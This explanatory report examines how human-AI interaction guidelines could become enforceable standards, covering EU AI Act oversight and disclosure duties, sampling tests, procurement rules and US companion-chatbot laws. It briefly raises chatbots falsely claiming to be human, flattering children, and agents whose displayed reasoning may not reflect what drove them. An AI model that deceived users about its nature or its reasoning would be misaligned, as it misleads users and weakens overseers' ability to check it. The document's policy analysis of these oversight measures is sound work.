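For the main test, the team recruited 49 people through a large software company, all with experience of interface design or research. Each examined one AI feature in one of 20 popular products, such as a web search engine, a music service or a voice assistant, and looked for examples of every guideline. After the team removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 responses remained. The product applied the guideline in 313 responses and violated it in 277, while 89 fell in between. In the other 106, the participant thought the guideline did not apply.

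This is good evidence that the guidelines describe things designers can recognise in real products. The study did not measure whether people do better with products that follow them. Products often did not make clear how well the AI worked or why it had done something. One participant wrote about a shopping site's recommendations, "I have no idea why this is being shown to me."

The team reworded nine guidelines after the test, and a panel of 11 experts preferred the new wording for eight of them. But five of the experts still found it hard to distinguish what a system can do from how well it can do it.

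On its current web page, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Microsoft calls the 18 guidelines "best practices". It explains that they were a response to practitioners who complained that "There aren't any real rules", though the resulting list is still not a set of rules.

### Google's and Apple's advice

Google released its *People + AI Guidebook* in May 2019, and Apple added machine learning to its *Human Interface Guidelines* that June (Zhao and Xu, *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, 2025). Google's guidebook covers many decisions that users never see, such as which tasks to automate, how to gather data and how to define success for the AI. It notes that a recommendation system that is useful 60 percent of the time could be a success or a failure, depending on the user and the purpose. Apple's advice focuses more on the interface, including how people give the system feedback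 and corrections, and how an app should present mistakes, confidence and limitations.

The companies' guidelines sometimes conflict. Microsoft encourages designers to let people give feedback during ordinary use, while Apple tells designers to request it only when necessary and not to ask for both positive and negative feedback. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under many chatbots' answers fit Microsoft's advice but go against Apple's. This conflict does no harm while both guidelines are optional, but a standards committee would have to choose between them.

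Google also warns in its guidebook that people expect too much of products that seem human, and tells designers to communicate the products' "algorithmic nature and limits" to avoid unintended deception. Microsoft's researchers had dropped similar advice from their guidelines.

### What changed with chatbots and agents

Most of the products in the 2019 study chose from a limited set of options, such as a route, a song or the next word. An activity tracker can satisfy the first guideline by listing what it measures. A general chatbot has no such list, because people can ask it anything and its abilities change with each new model. Its mistakes are also harder to notice. Listeners can tell that a recommended song is dull, but a false statement about a medicine may look just like a true one, so people may not know to correct it.

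Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, observe that Amershi and colleagues left open how to make oversight enforceable in products that generate content in several stages. Jerry and colleagues' system writes medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities. Software checks each text for readability and compares it with the prescription data. If the text scores too low or the dose doesn't match, a human reviewer has to deal with it before the patient sees it. An auditor could test this rule by entering a wrong dose and checking whether the system holds the text back. But the team has not yet tested the design with users, and a text that passes every automatic check can still confuse a patient.

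Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks such as shopping or writing software with little supervision. Users may catch an agent's mistake too late for the guideline "support efficient correction" to help, because payments and sent emails are hard to undo. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines the interfaces of 22 agents and identifies six design patterns that governments could require.

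| Pattern | What it gives the user | What would be hard to test |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step record of the agent's work | Whether the displayed reasoning is what really drove the agent |
| Transfer of control | A way to stop the agent or take over | What happens to actions already under way |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites, such as a bank's | Whether the user is paying attention |
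| Custom rules | A say in which actions need approval | How the agent interprets an ambiguous rule |
| Editable memory | A way to read, correct and delete what the agent has stored | Whether people can find the setting |
| Visible sandbox | A sign that the agent is working in a closed-off environment, and whether the barrier is holding | The state of the barrier, which has no agreed measure |

Most of these patterns make products easier to use, so companies already have good reasons to build them. Feng and colleagues want regulation partly to stop companies from removing the patterns later. They would start with the ones companies have least reason to adopt, and their example is displaying the sandbox's condition, which few products do.

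That order of priorities makes sense in principle, but it would start with the pattern that is hardest to test. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor measure could persuade people that a broken sandbox was sound. Editable memory would be an easier place to start. A tester could give the agent a false fact, delete it, and check whether the agent still uses it. A regulator could also limit how many clicks it takes to reach the setting, much as California's privacy rules compare the steps for accepting and refusing.

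### Could two evaluators agree on a pass?

Amershi and colleagues did not measure how often their participants would have agreed that a product passed, so the last column below is an estimate based on the wording of eight of the guidelines and participants' written comments on them.

| Guideline | What an evaluator would have to find out | Likely agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Provide global controls | Whether there are settings for what the AI monitors and how it behaves | High |
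| Support efficient dismissal | How many steps it takes to close or ignore the AI | High, once somebody sets a maximum |
| Notify users about changes | Whether a notice accompanied each update | High, with access to the developer's update records |
| Make clear why the system did what it did | Whether there is an explanation, and whether it is good enough | High on its existence, low on its quality |
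| Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Whether users can tell how often the AI is wrong | Low |
| Limit services when in doubt | When the AI was uncertain | Low without access to the model |
| Update and adapt cautiously | How the product has changed over weeks or months | Low in a single session |
| Mitigate social biases | Which stereotypes are unfair, and whether the product reinforces them | Low |

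Participants disagreed about bias. One saw nothing in a voice assistant that could reinforce a social bias, while another objected that its default female voice suggested a secretary. One thought a navigation app could not be biased, while another noticed that its walking times assumed a healthy user. The participants who found no bias were not necessarily careless. One participant asked, "Who defines what is undesirable and unfair?" Amershi and colleagues suggest a more diverse group of evaluators, which would probably find more problems, but somebody would still have to decide which problems count as failures.

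Agreement is most likely on guidelines about buttons, settings and notices, and harder to reach on guidelines about what the AI says or decides. A law limited to the first group would be fairly easy to enforce. It would ensure that people could switch an AI feature off, but they might still not know when to do so.

### Rewriting a guideline as a test

By "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", Amershi and colleagues mean that the user should understand how often the AI may make mistakes. A success criterion modeled on WCAG might read: "Before the user asks the first question, the product displays the percentage of questions that its current model answered correctly in a published set of at least 1,000, covering the uses for which the company advertises the product."

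Two testers could check whether the figure is on the screen, matches the test record and belongs to the current model. But users would learn less from it than they might expect. Suppose 900 of the questions are easy and the model answers 98 percent of them correctly, while the other 100 concern drug interactions and it answers 68 percent of those correctly. It has answered 882 + 68 = 950 of the 1,000 correctly, so the product displays 95 percent. A user who asks about a drug interaction sees that figure but faces a 32 percent chance of a wrong answer.

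The company would also have a reason to choose easy questions, unless an outside body chose them. Some products that follow the guideline well would fail the criterion too. One participant praised a music service for introducing its suggestions with "we think you'll like". The phrase makes clear that the service is guessing, which is about all people need to know about a song suggestion, but it would fail because it contains no percentage.

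A second version could require a confidence level beside each answer. If the product labels 500 answers "90 percent sure", about 450 of them should be right. This version comes closer to the guideline's purpose because the label applies to the question the person asked. However, the model must be able to estimate its own reliability, and an accurate label doesn't help readers who ignore it.

A third version could test whether users can estimate how often the product is wrong. They would use it for half an hour, and it would pass if most of their estimates were within ten percentage points of the actual error rate. This version follows the guideline most closely of the three, but it is also the most expensive to check.

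### Testing output that varies

A web page's contrast ratio is the same every time someone measures it, but an AI product may respond differently to the same words on another day or for another user. Amershi and colleagues noted this variation before chatbots became common. A tester who gets one good answer from a chatbot has learned little about the next one, so any requirement on what the AI says must be tested on a sample of answers.

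Suppose a tester asks a chatbot whether it is human in 300 separate conversations, and it says it is an AI every time. If it fails to do so in a fraction p of such conversations, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which equals 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. A chatbot that failed more often would have less than a one in 20 chance of a perfect result, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

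A rate just below 1 percent may still be too high. If people ask the question a million times a day, nearly 10,000 of the answers could be false. To bring the limit down to 0.1 percent, the tester would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

A regulator that used "no failures in 300" as its pass mark would also fail some good products and pass some poor ones.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
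|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A company whose chatbot fails 0.5 percent of the time has a 22 percent chance of passing the test on a single attempt, but about a 72 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. So the rules would have to require companies to report every attempt.

The result also holds only for the kind of conversations in the sample. Politely asking "Are you an AI?" in English 300 times does not show how the chatbot responds to a lonely user who begs it in Spanish to say that it is real, or how it answers when a company has told it to play a human sales agent called Emma. A regulator could sample real conversations to see how the product usually behaves, or write difficult prompts to see how it behaves under pressure. The two samples could give very different failure rates for the same chatbot.

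Finally, the result of the 300 conversations applies only to the version of the model that the tester used, so it goes out of date when the company replaces or retrains the model. Accessibility reports also go out of date when a website changes, but the website's owner can usually see which pages changed, whereas a new or retrained model may alter any of the chatbot's answers.

Some parts of an AI product don't vary like this, such as a permanent label above the chat window that reads "AI system". A tester can check the label once for each version of the screen. A legislature that wants a cheap and reliable test should require a fixed label where one would serve the purpose, and reserve sampling for duties that depend on what the AI says.

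### International, IEEE and Chinese standards

The number of formal AI standards is growing, but few deal with the interface. In July 2026, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards and had 48 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, is a process standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

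Some of the committee's other documents deal more directly with what users see. ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, classifies the information people might need about an AI system. ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, covers how a person can observe an automated system's state and take control of it, which overlaps with Feng and colleagues' second pattern. ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, and a document on "AI-enhanced nudging" were still in development in July. The title of ISO/IEC 42105 describes it as guidance, so it will probably consist mostly of recommendations.

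The general principles of ISO's ergonomics committee, such as self-descriptiveness and controllability, apply to AI products too, but they still have no pass mark. The committee's 2020 report on robots and autonomous systems identifies problems but does not set requirements.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that also publishes standards, has tried to make one of these qualities, transparency, measurable. Its standard for autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, defines a scale of transparency levels for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. A buyer could specify a level in a contract, but no one has to.

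In China, five government bodies issued a plan for national AI standards in July 2020 and made human-AI interaction one of its key technical areas. According to Zhao and Xu, the plan concentrates on ways of communicating with machines, such as gestures, speech, eye tracking and brain-computer connections. Such standards help products recognise what people do, but are less relevant to whether people can understand or correct the result. China's ergonomics committee is also responsible for a design guideline on interaction with intelligent systems, which is closer to Microsoft's list.

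### The European duty of human oversight

The most important standards for enforcement are the ones Europe is writing to support the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI. The Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score people's credit. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools". Unlike the old directive on office screens, the Act applies to those who design the product.

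Article 14 resembles part of Microsoft's list. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14: a checklist and an experiment with the people who will do the overseeing. The checklist questions in the table follow the paper's examples where it gives them, and the experiments in the table are illustrations.

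| What overseers must be able to do | Nearest Microsoft guidelines | Checklist question | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Make clear what the system can do, and how well | Have they had training? | Can they predict which cases it will get wrong? |
| Stay aware that they may trust it too much | None | Has someone told them? | How many planted errors do they catch? |
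| Interpret its output correctly | Make clear why the system did what it did | Is there an explanation? | Do they draw the right conclusion from it? |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Support efficient dismissal and correction | Is there an override function? | Do they override the right cases? |
| Stop it safely | Support efficient dismissal | Is there a stop button? | Do they stop it in time? |

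A checklist is cheap to apply, and two auditors would mostly agree on the answers. But a bank could tick every box while its loan officers accept whatever the computer recommends. The bank could test for this by hiding 20 wrong recommendations among 180 correct ones and counting how many of each an officer overrides. It would need both counts because an officer who overrode every recommendation would catch all 20 errors.

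Such experiments need time and specialists, and a result from a bank may not apply to a hospital. Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist first and running an experiment where it leaves doubt. That would require fewer experiments, but a checklist could also give a clear answer that is wrong. It would be safer to require an experiment wherever an overlooked error could do serious harm, as the FDA does for medical devices.

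Published methods still tend to rely on checklists. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, matched the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. They classed all seven of their checks on human oversight as "controls", which cover procedures and safeguards. For technical robustness, five of the seven checks were tests of how the system behaves.

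The draft European standard may improve on this. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft on human oversight, has separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. It also has a clause on testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. That clause is less than a page long, so companies will probably have to design much of the test themselves.

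A companion standard will cover the information that comes with a high-risk system. Article 13 requires the developer to supply clear instructions that describe the system's abilities and limits and explain how to oversee it. This requirement resembles Microsoft's first two guidelines, but the instructions go to the organisation that uses the system. The German engineering association VDE says in *Transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems* (2026) that developers should tailor them to that organisation's skills. A bank, for example, would receive the instructions for its credit-scoring software, but its customers would not. Article 50 separately covers telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

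### Late standards and a later law

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the Commission's request for AI standards in 2023. Their original deadline was April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. In 2025 the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the same month in which the duties on high-risk systems were due to take effect. Even if the bodies had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

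An early draft combined logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, which the Institute for Standardization of Serbia listed for comment in 2024. The committee later split it into three. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to save time by publishing AI standards without a final vote if the earlier round of comments and voting went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Comments from that earlier round must then wait for the standard's next version, so companies may have to work with faults that have already been reported.

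Despite the shortcut, the work missed the deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the logging part reached public comment only in May 2026. The German edition of the human oversight draft came out on 7 August, five days after the duties were originally due to begin, and DIN took comments until 7 October. In November, VDE still described the transparency part as a draft. The quality management standard, EN 18286, was ready by July, but it covers how a company manages compliance, not what an overseer sees on the screen.

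By then the EU had changed the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have safety rules (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One reason for the delay was to ensure that companies had the standards and other guidance before the duties applied (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

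Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the law did not strictly need them. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, companies cannot be sure whether they comply, and almost any form of oversight could count as compliant. The lack of standards was a better reason for delay than the US Justice Department had for postponing its web accessibility rule, whose standard, WCAG 2.1, had been available for years.

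In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU only gained time and left the Act's excessive demands in place. For human oversight, the extra time will help only if the standards bodies use it to decide what counts as effective oversight. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has meanwhile published a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, but following it brings no presumption of conformity.

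This work is also harder for outsiders to follow than the drafting of WCAG. In September 2025, after a complaint from a civil society organisation, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) announced an investigation into how the Commission ensures that the process is transparent and inclusive. WCAG is free to read, but the German edition of the human oversight draft costs at least €105.20, which may discourage a small charity that wants to comment on several drafts.

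### What government buyers require

Accessibility requirements gained much of their early force through government purchasing. Governments now have purchasing rules for AI too, but these mainly cover data, security and risk, with little about the interface.

The US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21, on using AI, requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. M-25-22, on buying AI, deals mainly with matters such as data rights and dependence on a single supplier. It also directs agencies to seek contract terms that require suppliers to notify them before adding new AI features. This resembles Microsoft's advice to notify users about changes, except that the notice goes to the agency.

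A third memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It carries out an executive order against political bias in AI. Agencies must obtain from the supplier instructions for users and a way for users to report output that breaks the order's principles. The reporting channel is the closest thing to an interface feature that any of the three memoranda requires, although an email address might satisfy this requirement.

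The executive order also requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This requirement is close to Microsoft's guideline on making clear how well a system works, and federal contracts can now include it. But the order sets no test, so an agency that wanted to enforce the requirement would have to choose test questions, decide what counts as acknowledging uncertainty and sample enough answers to estimate a failure rate.

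Section 508 also applies to AI products, so an agency can reject a chatbot if the contrast of the grey text on its "Send" button, calculated by a formula, falls below a set threshold. The agency has no comparable standard for deciding whether the chatbot makes clear how unreliable it is.

The EU's model contract clauses for buying AI, which public buyers can choose to attach to a contract, go further. The March 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version turns the AI Act's requirements into promises from the supplier to the buyer, including one to provide interface tools that allow effective oversight. A city that uses the full version when it buys software to rank social housing applications can therefore hold its supplier to that promise now, without waiting for December 2027.

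In a dispute, the city would still have to show what "effective" means. It could avoid much of the argument by writing a test into the contract, for example that trained housing officers must catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors while overriding no more than one in ten correct recommendations. The figures would be somewhat arbitrary, but the city has to agree on them with only one supplier.

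## Laws that require AI systems to identify themselves

The European Union and a growing number of US states now require chatbots to display a notice that they are not human. Microsoft's researchers left the advice "Establish that the bot is not human" out of their 2019 guidelines because they considered it too specific to one kind of product. That specificity has helped it become law, since an inspector who opens a chatbot can usually see within seconds whether it displays a notice.

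In Europe, a company must tell users that they are dealing with an AI unless it can show that this is obvious. For adults, California requires the notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were dealing with a human. A company that isn't sure whether its customers can tell therefore has to add a notice in Europe, but might risk leaving it out in California.

### The European rule

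Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026, unaffected by the delay that moved the duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted on 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission wrote them for national authorities as well as companies, so a company that ignores them should be prepared to justify its approach.

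The duty falls on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. It applies even if the product is free, open-source or made outside the EU. If a bakery's website uses another company's chatbot, unchanged and under that company's name, the other company is responsible for the notice. If the bakery retrains the chatbot and offers it under its own name, the bakery becomes a provider too.

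The rule covers two-way exchanges with chatbots, voice assistants and robots, but not spam filters or translation tools. Customer service staff may use AI to draft emails without telling anyone if they properly review the replies and send them themselves. Merely giving an employee the chance to step in does not remove the duty to disclose the AI. This boundary will be hard to police because the Commission does not define a proper review. For example, it is unclear whether an employee who approves 200 drafts an hour, spending 18 seconds on each, has properly reviewed them.

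No notice is necessary if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt. A company cannot argue that everyone has heard of chatbots, because people who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one. The exception also does not cover a product open to the general public if its users include people who find AI harder to recognise, such as children or the elderly. It mainly covers specialist tools, such as coding assistants available only to professional developers, and a few consumer products, such as computer-controlled characters in some single-player games, but not lifelike robot pets.

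Another exception covers AI that the law authorises for criminal investigations, such as an undercover AI agent. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself.

### What counts as a notice

People must receive the notice by their first interaction, which for a chatbot means at least once at the start of each session. Companies can choose its form. A chatbot might open with a sentence identifying itself as an AI and keep a label beside the text box. The Commission also lists notices that are not enough by themselves.

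| Notice | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|
| A clause in the terms of service | Users can easily miss it |
| Metadata or a watermark that only software can read | Users cannot perceive it |
| The word "assistant" | It could describe a person |
| "Services on this website use AI" | It does not identify which ones |
| "This system uses LLMs" | It names a technology without explaining that the user is not talking to a human |

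Much like the techniques and common failures that W3C publishes alongside WCAG, these examples settle the easy cases. Two inspectors would agree that a chatbot called "Anna, your assistant" has no adequate notice if nothing else in the conversation or on the screen mentions AI. They could still disagree about a small label in a corner, because the Commission sets no minimum size.

Accessibility law settles some of these disagreements, since the notice must meet any accessibility requirements that already apply to the product. Article 50 adds none. On a public library's website, for example, a small "AI" label in grey (#777777) on white would fail the European standard's contrast criterion even if it were prominently placed.

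One prominent notice at the start is likely to be enough for most products. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier situations, such as when users are children, might become attached to a companion chatbot, or are seeking financial or health advice. It sets no interval for these reminders, but wants companies not to show them so often that people stop noticing them.

A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about what it is. An inspector would have to sample conversations to check this, because a label alone does not show that the system will answer truthfully.

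The rules for agents are even harder to check. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Its developer often cannot predict who will answer, so the Commission expects the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to reach a person. It should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. Two agents do not need to identify themselves when they exchange messages that no human will see. To test compliance, an inspector would have to set the agent a range of tasks and read its emails and call transcripts.

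### Fines and the code of practice

National market surveillance authorities enforce the rule, or the EU's AI Office if a company built the chatbot on its own general-purpose model. Anyone may complain to these authorities. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million up to €150,000.

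The EU also has a code of practice on AI-generated content, published on 10 June 2026. It covers Article 50's separate duties to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and to label deepfakes and certain published texts, but it does not cover chatbot notices. If the Commission judges such a code adequate, companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, and authorities will mainly check whether they follow it. Companies that do not sign can expect more questions from authorities. Chatbot developers have no equivalent code and must rely on the non-binding guidelines.

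The EU also gave chatbot developers less time, since the duty to notify users applied to both old and new chatbots from August 2026, while providers of older generative systems had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

### From intent to effect in the United States

California's 2018 bot law forbids people to use a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity with the intent to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. A prosecutor has to prove intent, and the law doesn't cover a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking for hours but doesn't try to sell them anything or influence their vote.

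New York's first chatbot law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, dropped intent as a test. Since November 2025 it has applied to AI companions, which the Rockland County Business Journal describes as software that simulates human relationships, for example by acting as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Its test is whether a reasonable person would be misled, whatever the company intended.

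| Law | When users must receive a notice | Reminders | Penalties and remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2018) | When someone would otherwise be using a bot to deceive people about a sale or a vote | None | None of its own |
| New York's Article 47 (2025) | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | At least every three hours | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
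| California's SB 243 (2026) | When a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | At least every three hours for known minors | Injured people can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus court orders and legal fees |
| Article 50(1) of the AI Act (2026) | By the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious | In riskier situations, with no set interval | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |

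The American three-hour rule is more exact than anything in the Commission's guidelines, and a tester can check it with a clock. But a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every evening would never receive a reminder. SB 243 also does not define a "continuing" interaction, so a company and a tester could disagree about whether the three-hour count restarts after a dinner break.

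SB 243 covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, with exceptions for customer service bots, some video game characters and some voice assistants. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says the law probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, because its definition depends on what a system can do rather than how the company markets it.

The private right of action could attract serial lawsuits, as the ADA did over websites. However, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury, and may struggle to show that a missing notice caused it.

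### Twelve state laws

Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September, 12 states had companion chatbot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine will take effect in 2027.

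| Subject | Common requirement | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | All 12 laws require a clear notice | Some require it at the start, others repeatedly or permanently on screen |
| Crisis protocols | All 12 require companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs |
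| Minors | All except New York and Rhode Island added protections, such as limits on sexual content | Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia's duty is narrower |

The disclosure laws differ more than they appear to in the table. California requires no notice to an adult who would not be misled. Washington goes furthest because it also requires companies to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human, whoever the user is. California's SB 243 has no such rule for adults, so a companion chatbot could display its notice and then insist in conversation that it is human.

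The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. Most apply to chatbots that seem human and sustain relationships, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, apart from listed exceptions. Connecticut also has its own rule for minors, which forbids companies to offer them a chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. General-purpose models would have difficulty passing this test because they can produce almost any kind of text.

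Crisis protocols are harder to assess than notices, because an inspector would have to judge whether the company recognises a user in danger and responds well. Oregon requires companies to draw on clinical best practices when deciding how to help someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. Hawaii's law and California's SB 243 refer to clinical practice indirectly, by requiring "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, though Tobey and colleagues list only Hawaii alongside Oregon.

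### Stricter rules for children

California and New York have both passed stricter laws since that count. California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September. It takes effect in January 2027, though most of its duties start in July. It replaces SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors with a notice "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", in language and a format suitable for children. By default, the statute, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also limits children's sessions to one hour and their total use of a company's chatbots to two hours a day. A child would reach the old three-hour mark only if a parent changed the settings.

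The old rule appears to lapse in January, six months before its replacement starts. During those months, California would have no reminder rule specifically for children, but the general notice would still be required for anyone who might be misled.

Adam's Law also borrows from process standards. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies that allow children to use their chatbots must test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Independent auditors must check that the companies comply with the law. Unlike the FDA's guidance on medical devices, the statute suggests no minimum number of participants, so a company could in principle claim that a handful of families is representative.

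New York's second law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), governs what a chatbot may say to a child. The governor signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists 12 "unsafe" features and applies to most conversational AI, except workplace systems and tools that can respond only on a narrow subject.

Some of the 12 features would be easy to test. For instance, a chatbot must not use personal matters that a child mentioned in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours ago. A tester could mention a parents' divorce on Monday and see whether the chatbot brings it up on Tuesday. Other features require the same kind of judgement as Microsoft's guideline on social bias. The law forbids "flattery or sycophancy", and two testers could disagree about whether "That's a great question" is flattery or ordinary politeness.

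The ban on answers "framed as" a chatbot's personal opinions applies even if the child asks for an opinion. A 15-year-old who wants to know which of two poems is better might get only a comparison of them. The chatbot also must not suggest that it is a fictional character who is human or alive, which could rule out a history lesson in which it plays Cleopatra.

California and New York also differ in how they treat mistakes. Adam's Law requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human or flattering a child excessively, so a company with good safeguards has a defence if its chatbot does either once. New York's law does not include this wording, and its attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law does not define what counts as a single violation, but if 0.1 percent of a million answers to children contained flattery and a court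 counted each one separately, the maximum penalty would be $25 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

The New York statute's age provisions are also awkward. The statute defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18. But a company may offer the forbidden features only to users whose age it has checked by an approved method, so it cannot protect itself by not checking. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the Business Council, a business lobby group, objects that the two provisions contradict each other. Still, it is fairly clear that in practice a company must either check every user's age or remove the features for everyone.

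Colorado's attorney general published draft rules on 11 August that fill in some of the detail. They would accept largely the same age checks as California's proposal, according to Eichen and Leong. California's proposal accepts facial analysis, official identification and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, but not a user's own statement of their age. Companies may therefore be able to build one age check for both states, even though the rules on what to show a child still differ.

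In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services. They called for a prominent notice that the user is dealing with an AI, with further reminders at first use, at a new login and when a user shows signs of dependence. After two hours of continuous use, the service would prompt the user to take a break. The draft combined a fixed interval, like the American laws, with reminders that depend on risk, like the European guidelines. The reminder for signs of dependence would be the hardest part to enforce, since a company would have to monitor intimate conversations to find them.

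### Who shaped the laws

Companies helped write some of the laws that regulate them. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies had heavy input into many state bills, and that some of the resulting laws exempt most of the popular chatbots.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled Oregon's new law but had changes that favoured companies. Five left out chatbots built into another service, which could exempt products from Google and Meta. The bills also limited lawsuits by affected people, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Narrow definitions of when a company knows a user is a child could let it avoid the stricter duties that apply to children.

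Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about whether it had helped write the bills. The similar wording suggests some coordination, though state legislators often copy one another. Every state in the group except Arizona has since passed a chatbot law, though Nebraska's passed under a different bill number.

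The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said it had not seen a model bill. It also criticised the provisions on when a company knows that a user is a child. It argued that Hawaii's, for example, could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about people's behaviour. In its view, nobody can verify a child's age without invading privacy. The cryptographic methods in California's proposal partly address that objection, but facial scans and identity documents do not.

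Industry involvement is not necessarily a defect. Google and Microsoft employees also helped write WCAG, though in a more open process. An exemption for chatbots inside other services is harder to defend, because people need to know they are talking to an AI whether they reach it through its own app or a search engine.

California's laws also changed under negotiation. In June 2025, SB 243 still limited the use of chatbots to boost engagement, according to Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025), but the final text does not include those limits. The magazine Governing reported that the bill narrowed considerably and lost support. OpenAI took part in the negotiations over Adam's Law, according to Forlini's *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (2026). The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding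 in ChatGPT, and whose family is suing OpenAI. Despite OpenAI's involvement, the law is much more demanding than the one it amends. It passed the state Senate by 39 votes to none, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

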